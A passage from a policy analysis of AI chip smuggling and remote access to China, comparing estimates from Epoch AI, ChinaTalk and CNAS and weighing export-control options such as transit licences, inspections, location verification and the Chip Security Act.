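Averaging the two estimates narrows the range, as it should if their errors are unrelated. But Epoch AI's combined range probably understates the uncertainty somewhat, because some of the errors are probably related. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both estimates depend on what a small group of reporters and investigators found.

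Epoch AI says its median estimate of smuggled computing power is roughly a third of China's total, but that total excludes rented chips. If rented chips are included and Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 replaces ChinaTalk's lower smuggling figure, smuggling's share is about 22 per cent.

### Trade records and earlier estimates

Customs records provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia reported $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

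Smuggling would explain the gap well. Smugglers have to deceive officials in Malaysia, but they have less reason to lie to officials in China, because importing and selling the chips breaks no Chinese law. At the manufacturers' prices in Epoch AI's case list, about $15,000 to $37,500 per H100-equivalent, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 85,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly an eighth to a third of Epoch AI's median estimate, which is plausible for one transit country among several.

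The gap could have other causes, though. If a server made in Malaysia travels through Hong Kong, China may record it as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. But the comparison misses any shipment that smugglers disguised as other goods in China's records too.

Searching individual shipping records finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, covered six months of government records and counted only chips named in the documents. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

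The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the first detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling to China. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median of 140,000 chips for 2024, the only year it covered, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modelled two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and real cloud companies that order large quantities and send some on to China. The think tank also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though sellers may exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips.

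The similar estimates from CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI confirm one another less than independent estimates would. ChinaTalk took the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own for 2025, while Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the CNAS model. A single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Super Micro charges became public.

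Later reporting could raise the numbers again. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China, more than in all 12 of Epoch AI's cases combined. The report relies on two people who know her, and prosecutors have not charged her. Some of the chips may already be counted in the Megaspeed figure.

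### Nvidia's account

Nvidia denied for years that chips were being diverted on a significant scale. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company's earlier position that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". By October 2026 Nvidia was calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

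At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the company's earlier statements, Huang replied that they were "not a lie".

Smuggling is a major source of computing power for China when measured against what the country would have had without it, which is the relevant comparison for an export control on China. Calling it a "drop in the bucket" is defensible if the comparison is with the whole world, since Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3 per cent of all the AI computing power sold.

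### Rented chips

Estimates of remote access vary even more, because cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimates the amount at between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents.

The upper figure starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that the main chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves 16 million, and then the capacity set aside for leading American AI developers, which leaves 11 million. Further deductions among smaller buyers leave 9 million. This is everything that Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and they would have to outbid nearly every other customer to get it. The lower figure is the total of what journalists have reported, and King thinks the real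 amount is probably close to this lower figure.

ChinaTalk's median of about 1 million comes from a simulation that starts with large projects in South-East Asia. The biggest uncertainty is a cluster that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. ChinaTalk then adds ranges for data centres elsewhere and applies a multiplier to account for unreported deals. Like Epoch AI's detection rate, this multiplier substitutes for information that only the companies have.

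Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan. Those chips supply about 34,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, nearly as much as all the A800s sold to China. Carnegie Endowment finds solid evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries, but much less evidence that they rent from clouds in the United States. It suspects that they avoid American data centres because the US government can more easily gather intelligence there.

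### Why owned and rented chips don't add up neatly

A buyer can use a chip for as long as it works, but a renter can use it only for the length of the contract. Renting 1,000 H100s for three months provides 250 chip-years of computing, while buying them provides 5,000 if they last five years. Counting chips gives 1,000 H100s in both cases, so it matters whether an estimate of rented chips includes short contracts. Many of the largest contracts are long. Carnegie says that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's capacity for five to seven years, which may be most of a chip's useful life.

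The two kinds of estimate also count the same chip under different countries. Epoch AI's ownership database assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total. Anyone who adds ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips to that total also has to subtract those chips from the cloud companies' share to avoid counting them twice.

Megaspeed's chips could be counted twice within China's own total, once as rented capacity in an estimate based on its contracts with Alibaba and again as smuggled chips in an estimate based on the failed audit. Smuggled chips can also be rented out inside China. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing filings show the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers there from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the filings. Those servers belong in the smuggling total, not the remote-access total.

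The usefulness of each kind of chip is less clear. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong for a single large cluster, where the chips exchange model updates with each other rather than with computers in China. Carnegie says Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in South-East Asia. Smuggled chips may be harder to use in large clusters, since Nvidia won't service them. ChinaTalk's totals also include chips that have worn out, which inflates the figures for older purchases most.

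Rented capacity was forecast to grow fastest. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an IFP forecast that rented capacity would rise from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while China's total would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. The report appeared in October, a few weeks before the remote access rule took effect, so the forecast for rented chips may now be too high.

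### Licensed purchases and Chinese chips as a yardstick

The US government expected some of this demand to move to licensed H200s. Grunewald forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with licensed H200s supplying about 60 per cent. That would have meant roughly 440,000 H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent. The low end of the forecast implied about 200,000. By November, however, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025.

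Chinese chip companies have supplied far more. ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of their 904,000 H100-equivalents to Huawei, from 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. The H100-equivalents are calculated from the chips' stated speeds, which they may not reach in practice. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

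Some of the Chinese total also depends on circumvention. A 910B uses one main processor die and a 910C uses two, so Huawei needed about 1.9 million dies for the chips that ChinaTalk counts. Lennart Heim estimates that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies for Sophgo, which would have been enough for all of those chips, but nobody outside the companies knows how many of Huawei's dies came from SMIC instead. If most came from TSMC, and Huawei used Sophgo as a front, illicit evasion has supplied much more of China's computing power than the smuggling estimates show.

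## Which policies address which category

ChinaTalk estimates that no single route supplies as much as half of China's computing power, so a policy that closes only one leaves most of the supply in place. The main policy designs also differ in which category they can affect.

| Policy | Technical gaps | Legal workarounds | Illicit evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter or additional performance limits | Close a known gap until the next redesign | No effect | No effect on chips already over the limit |
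| Letters to single firms and other discretionary controls | Can stop a redesigned chip at once, if officials act | Can stop a named sale | Little effect |
| Wider scope (more buyers, places or services) | No effect | Closes the routes it names | Turns some lawful conduct into violations that BIS must then detect |
| Worldwide licences with country caps | No effect | Limit the chips available to rent abroad | Limit how many chips a transit country can import |
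| Licences for transit countries | No effect | Show officials who is buying | Allow a check before shipment, but miss other countries |
| Customer checks | No effect | Can reveal a Chinese parent company | Stop careless sellers, not dishonest ones |
| Inspections | No effect | Can show who uses a data centre | Find missing chips, often late |
| Location verification | No effect | No effect, since a rented chip is where it should be | Finds chips that run in the wrong place or stop answering |
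| More BIS staff and rewards for informants | Staff can update limits sooner | Staff can review more licences | Produce more cases |
| Licensed sales to China | Make redesign less worthwhile | Reduce demand for rented chips | Reduce demand for the licensed model, less so for better ones |

### Technical gaps: published limits or official discretion

A published limit lets a chip designer plan products years ahead, but it also shows the designer which specifications to reduce, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20. Limiting more properties makes the next redesign more expensive. BIS moved in that direction in January 2026, when it made chips eligible for case-by-case licensing to China if they had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. However, these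 limits apply only to chips that already need a licence, so they don't affect a chip like the H20.

Officials can avoid the redesign problem by writing to a single company to say that a product needs a licence, because nobody can design a chip to sit just below an unpublished limit. But the company can't plan for the letter either, which can be expensive. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over the H20. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so BIS has to write again if a competitor offers a similar chip.

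The main weakness of discretion is that it has no effect until officials use it. They took about 17 months to act on the H20, then relented a few months later. A published limit would at least have applied from the first day, and relaxing it would have required a new rule.

Under BIS's 2023 rule, sellers of chips in the lower class of the 3A090 entry and of the fastest gaming cards could notify BIS, wait up to 25 days and then export without a licence if BIS didn't object. The H20 fell just below the range this procedure covered, so Nvidia didn't have to notify BIS. If the notification requirement had covered every data-centre chip with a TPP above 1,600, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before first selling the H20. Extending the requirement would delay exports of harmless products by a few weeks, which seems acceptable if it avoids both a surprise ban and a year of lawful sales that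 officials later regret.

### Legal workarounds: the AI Diffusion Rule and the cost of wider scope

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt to remove workarounds. It required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy with few restrictions, while countries under an arms embargo faced refusal. The remaining countries were each capped at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could apply for larger allowances.

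A country cap works even if nobody knows who the final user is. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. If they were at least as fast as H100s, they would have amounted to nearly three times the standard cap for one country, and Megaspeed would have needed a special authorisation whatever it said about its customers. Caps would also have limited how many chips Chinese companies could rent in South-East Asia.

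The rule was weaker against small-scale smuggling. Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without the chips counting against the country's cap. The 400 A100s in the Tampa case would have used about 7 per cent of one buyer's allowance, and a smuggler who reached the limit could have set up another company.

The rule would mostly have burdened buyers with no connection to China. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were all capped. The cap was a fixed amount of TPP, so it would have allowed fewer chips as they improved: 49,900 H100s, but only 19,750 GB200s. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to relations with countries in the middle group.

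The rules that replaced it are narrower. The data-centre provision of November 2026 covers computing power supplied to Chinese companies, and the suspended 50 percent rule, if it returns in January, will cover companies owned by listed firms. Under both, most foreign buyers do not have to apply for a licence, but the rules depend on somebody correctly identifying the customer. That takes far more investigation than the earlier rule, which was broad and easy to apply, and BIS needs a budget large enough to do it.

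### Licences for transit countries

In 2023, BIS tried to close smuggling routes through third countries by requiring licences for 43 more countries, but it left out Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which all appear as declared destinations in later smuggling cases. The rule may not have pushed smugglers there, since all three already had large electronics industries.

The November 2026 rule adds those three countries, along with Indonesia and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system and listings for the companies involved. These threats give Malaysian officials a reason to look for smugglers who may not be breaking any Malaysian law.

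Buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent don't need the new licence if they meet reporting conditions. This exemption spares American cloud companies, but it relies heavily on nationality as a sign of honesty. Janford Realtor in Tampa, Hao Global in Houston and EarthMade in Los Angeles were all American companies. A similar company could open a Malaysian branch and, at least on paper, qualify. How well the exemption works will depend on what buyers have to report and whether BIS reviews the reports.

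The requirement also burdens honest buyers. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, who fears the rule could end up "vilifying an entire region". He accepts its purpose but says it adds another layer of compliance for customers who have already passed background checks.

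### Customer checks and inspections

A licence application helps only if somebody checks the claims in it. Caro (2026), in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, argues that the central issue in chip controls is who is responsible for knowing where the chips go. Under current law, Nvidia generally isn't liable when a reseller diverts its chips unless it had "knowledge" of the diversion, though it can't protect itself by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

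In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) find that exporters mostly collect basic details such as a company's name, address and financial statements. They recommend that in high-risk cases sellers obtain the owners' names and shares, the data centre's address and the intended use, and check these against government lists and business registries. BIS could then match the sellers' reports against shipping records and look for large buyers with no report on file.

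Comparing a customer's business with its order takes little effort, and it would have flagged Janford Realtor, a chip buyer whose name suggests a real estate business. But prosecutors say that Janford's supplier was part of the scheme, in which case it had no reason to act on such a check. Avellar and Grunewald propose using independent auditors accredited by BIS, a system that doesn't exist yet. The Super Micro case suggests that exporters shouldn't choose their own auditors, since prosecutors allege that a manager at the company arranged for a "friendly" one.

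Inspectors can check the chips themselves, and they don't need to look at all of them. If a fraction *m* of the chips at a site is missing and an inspector asks to see *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If a tenth of a site's chips are missing, a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the site holds 1,000 chips or 100,000. The calculation assumes that the inspector can recognise a fake. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who guides the visit, examining labels for tampering and testing that the equipment works, which would have exposed the dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment.

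Video inspections cost less, but a data centre could show the inspector an AI-generated picture. The inspector can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. A more unusual proposal would require owners to send chips, chosen by serial number, to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips.

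Researchers disagree about that proposal. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, but Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in an interview that his team concluded mail-in inspections aren't secure enough (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). The main danger is probably that an owner moves a serial number to another chip. An embassy could detect this by powering up the chip and checking its built-in cryptographic identity, but the equipment and trained staff this requires would cancel much of the saving.

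Inspections also have a more basic limit, because a chip inspector visits the address on the paperwork. The visit can show that chips are missing from an address in Johor, but not where they went. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme.

### Staff, budget and rewards for informants

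BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 it had one export control officer covering both South-East Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice the roughly $191 million it received in 2025. The requested amount is less than the value of the servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short of resources even with the increase, so they favour methods that put most of the work on companies.

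Some of the money will also go to administering the new rules. BIS now has to review licences for five more countries and applications from data centres with Chinese customers, many of them before February 2027. If it doesn't hire enough people, it can either approve applications with little scrutiny or keep honest buyers waiting. A larger budget also wouldn't settle the accusation that Commerce officials obstructed investigations, which is about their intentions.

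Rewards for informants could partly make up for the shortage of investigators. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill from 2025, proposed paying informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that resulted from their information. An American design-software supplier agreed to pay a $95 million penalty in 2025, and the reward on a penalty of that size would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. Smuggling requires help from people who might find such a reward tempting, such as warehouse workers who change labels or technicians who set up dummy servers.

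Rewards for informants would work better against large companies than against shell companies. Prosecutors said that Hao Global had virtually no assets, so an informant's share of any fine might be worth little unless Congress also funded rewards from seized goods or a separate fund. A worker in Malaysia or China who reports an employer may face retaliation that US law can't prevent.

### How location verification works

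Location verification would let officials check far more chips than inspectors could visit. Satellite positioning works badly for this, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and easy to fake. The leading alternative measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number.
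2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip answered, and records the round-trip time.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip therefore can't be further away than:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore contacts a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait, and times the reply. If the reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 26 through optical fibre, where light travels a third more slowly.

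The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark server, but not that it is far from one. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected data centre in Johor. A smuggler gains nothing by adding delay, because the chip then fails to prove that it is nearby. Landmark servers have to be close to the chips, especially near China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply came back within about 0.9 milliseconds. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that set out the method in detail, describes it as much less precise than satellite positioning but precise enough for export controls.

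Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip look closer than it is. This works only if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds when it converts time into distance. If it uses the speed of light, as in the formula, a faster cable can't produce a false pass. Copying a chip's key is a more serious threat, because someone who extracted it could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave a small device in Johor to answer in its place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their physical differences instead of stored keys. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small tests.

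The method also can't detect a chip until it is installed and connected to a network, and smugglers often divert chips before that. A missing reply is still useful evidence if BIS knows when the chip should have started responding. In the Super Micro case, a requirement for servers to check in within 60 days of delivery would have raised an alarm by the summer of 2025, months before the Commerce Department's inspection, and non-working replicas couldn't have signed a reply. Officials can also track chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments.

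Feldgoise's team at CSET compared physical inspections with timing checks in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. The team judged these two methods to be the only ones that are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. But the simulations can't show how smugglers would respond, and Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

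### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia already has a version of this technology, free software called Fleet Intelligence that reports on the condition of a customer's chips and verifies their identity cryptographically. It also uses data from the servers and communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

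The software monitors more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were B200s, they would make up little more than 1 per cent of the AI computing power sold from 2022 to 2025. The new requirement would not have covered most of the buyers in the smuggling cases, because a shell company that claims to be buying for its own office isn't a neocloud. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and an alarm could cost it future sales. Huang told the Senate committee that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is a fair argument for reporting the results to BIS as well.

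### The Chip Security Act and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act would make such checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported or moved within a foreign country. This requirement would have to be in place within a year of enactment. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. By the same deadline, Commerce would also have to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to verify this or shows signs of tampering.

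The bill doesn't require timing checks, so Commerce could choose another mechanism from the list, such as "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the word "periodic" allows inspectors to announce their visits, which gives the owner time to prepare. The objection is a good one, because prosecutors say advance notice is how the dummy servers fooled inspectors. Commerce could solve the problem without changing the bill by making visits random or requiring timing checks as well.

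The deadlines are also long. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to impose the first mechanisms. The March version gives it a year, and allows up to two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce might not require the stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that of course it could comply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. But Nvidia now requires some customers to use location software,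 so it would struggle to argue that the basic method can't work.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The server range comes from an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of only "several dozen" servers. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 45 of the servers that EarthMade's owner allegedly ordered. These figures don't fully cover the work companies would have to do to register chips and investigate false alarms.

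**Security and trust.** Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain tracking features or hidden access, and Nvidia fears that foreign customers will see little difference between tracking and hidden access. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that timing checks reveal only a chip's approximate region, and that operators already collect more sensitive data, such as power use. This is right about the timing method itself, but any new code that answers outside messages gives attackers a possible way in, so outside experts should be able to examine it. Winning customers' trust may be harder than making the code secure, because customers who suspect the US government may not believe the experts.

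Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks therefore shouldn't be expected to deal with remote access, but that is a poor reason to reject them, since they would still help against smuggling.

### Three measures in the defence bill

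The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures that congressional leaders have put into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The text came out on 8 December 2026 as the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the House could vote on it the same week. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before any of the measures becomes law. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), lawmakers had worked on the measures for months before criticism of Huang and Nvidia sped them up.

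The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports and block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The H200 would remain available case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Act would limit the government's discretion to license better chips, which matters because the administration has changed its mind about the H20 and the H200 within the past two years. It would not address technical gaps or smuggling.

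The MATCH Act addresses chipmaking equipment from countries with looser rules than the United States, and would push allies to restrict more sales. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the final version is weaker than the original but would still ban the use of US technology in several advanced tools that companies can now send to China. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that foreign companies' existing factories in China, such as Samsung's and SK Hynix's, are exempt from the new equipment controls. The exemption protects South Korean allies from much of the cost, but those factories can keep receiving restricted machines, and BIS will have to make sure the machines stay there.

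McGuire says the defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access. BIS already did this in November, but a statute would stop a later administration from withdrawing the rule. Nvidia has asked Congress to put the remote access rules into law.

### Does closing one route just move demand to another?

Critics of the controls often argue that buyers will find another way. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

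1. Chinese companies want more computing power than they can lawfully get.
2. When one route closes, they can switch to another at little extra cost.
3. The other routes can expand enough to meet the extra demand.
4. So closing one route doesn't much reduce China's total.

Good evidence for the unmet demand includes the premium that buyers pay for smuggled chips and the size of the rental market. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes China's ability to obtain restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive".

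Buyers can switch routes more easily when the routes are similar. Changing the transit country is easy, because a smuggler needs little more than a new shell company and a different address. The five countries in the new rule don't include Taiwan, Japan or India, although prosecutors have already alleged shipments from Taiwan and a Japanese front company. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Splitting a rental contract among several operators is also fairly easy.

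Moving from renting to smuggling is much harder. A company that loses a large cluster in Johor has to find smuggled servers, a building and enough electricity in China, and it gets no service from Nvidia. If the remote access rule removed 500,000 H100-equivalents of rented capacity, smugglers would have to deliver more than ChinaTalk estimates they did in 2024 and 2025 combined to replace all of it. They would also face new licence requirements and more investigators.

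Chinese chips are the other likely replacement, and broad restrictions increase demand for them. But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, partly because of the limits on memory and equipment. Extra demand won't increase output until new factories open, although over several years it may help pay for those factories.

The conclusion is therefore too strong, because if Chinese companies replaced 40 per cent of the lost 500,000, they would still be 300,000 short and would have paid more for the replacements. Displacement cancels the effect of a rule only if they replace everything. It is a serious problem for rules that name particular countries or companies, but a smaller one for rules that close a whole kind of access. BIS would achieve more by covering all the plausible transit countries at once than by adding them after each indictment, but that comes close to the worldwide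 licensing it abandoned in 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund presents location verification as a way to avoid this choice, since officials could allow more exports if they could check where the chips went. This argument holds for smuggling, if the checks work, but not for rented chips.

### Do licensed sales weaken the motive to smuggle?

The opposite approach is to let Chinese companies buy some chips lawfully, as the January 2026 rule on the H200 does. Its supporters can argue as follows:

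1. People smuggle chips because Chinese buyers can't get them lawfully.
2. A licensed H200 is a good enough substitute for the chips they would otherwise smuggle.
3. Chinese companies can get enough H200s at an acceptable price.
4. So licensed sales reduce smuggling.

The first premise is largely true. Smugglers charge for the risk they take, and few buyers would pay them if Nvidia could deliver the same product with a warranty. Many of the chips handled by the ring that prosecutors broke up in December 2025 were H200s, so at least part of the illegal market overlapped with the licensed one.

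The argument that licensed sales would replace smuggling is weaker for newer chips. A B200 has about 2.3 times the arithmetic performance of an H200, and the 130 servers in the Keelung case contained B300s, which are newer still. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted in Transformer, said in 2025 that the banned Blackwell chips were still far better than anything China could make. Licensing an older model takes away the least advanced part of the smugglers' business, but they can move to newer chips, on which they probably earn more.

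Supply has been the biggest problem so far, mainly because of the Chinese government. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The American tariff and testing requirement also raise the price. With so few chips delivered, we can't learn much from 2026 about whether licensing reduces smuggling.

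Even if it does, it probably won't reduce China's computing power. Each licensed H200 adds one H100-equivalent, so the total falls only if each one prevents more than one H100-equivalent of smuggling. That seems very unlikely, since some buyers of licensed chips would never have dealt with smugglers. If Beijing let in the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, they alone would add almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025.

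Licensing therefore makes sense only to someone who values its other effects. BIS knows who bought a licensed chip and can set conditions on its use, American companies earn the revenue, and Chinese developers may stay dependent on Nvidia. The evidence for dependence is weak. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that H200 sales ease Chinese companies' shortage in the short term but do not appear to change China's drive to build its own chips. Beijing's import restrictions also suggest that this drive continues. CNAS (2026) adds that while chips are scarce, each one exported to China is one fewer for American companies and allies. The AI Overwatch Act would keep the H200 policy and ban Blackwell sales for 18 months, so smugglers would keep the customers who want the best chips.
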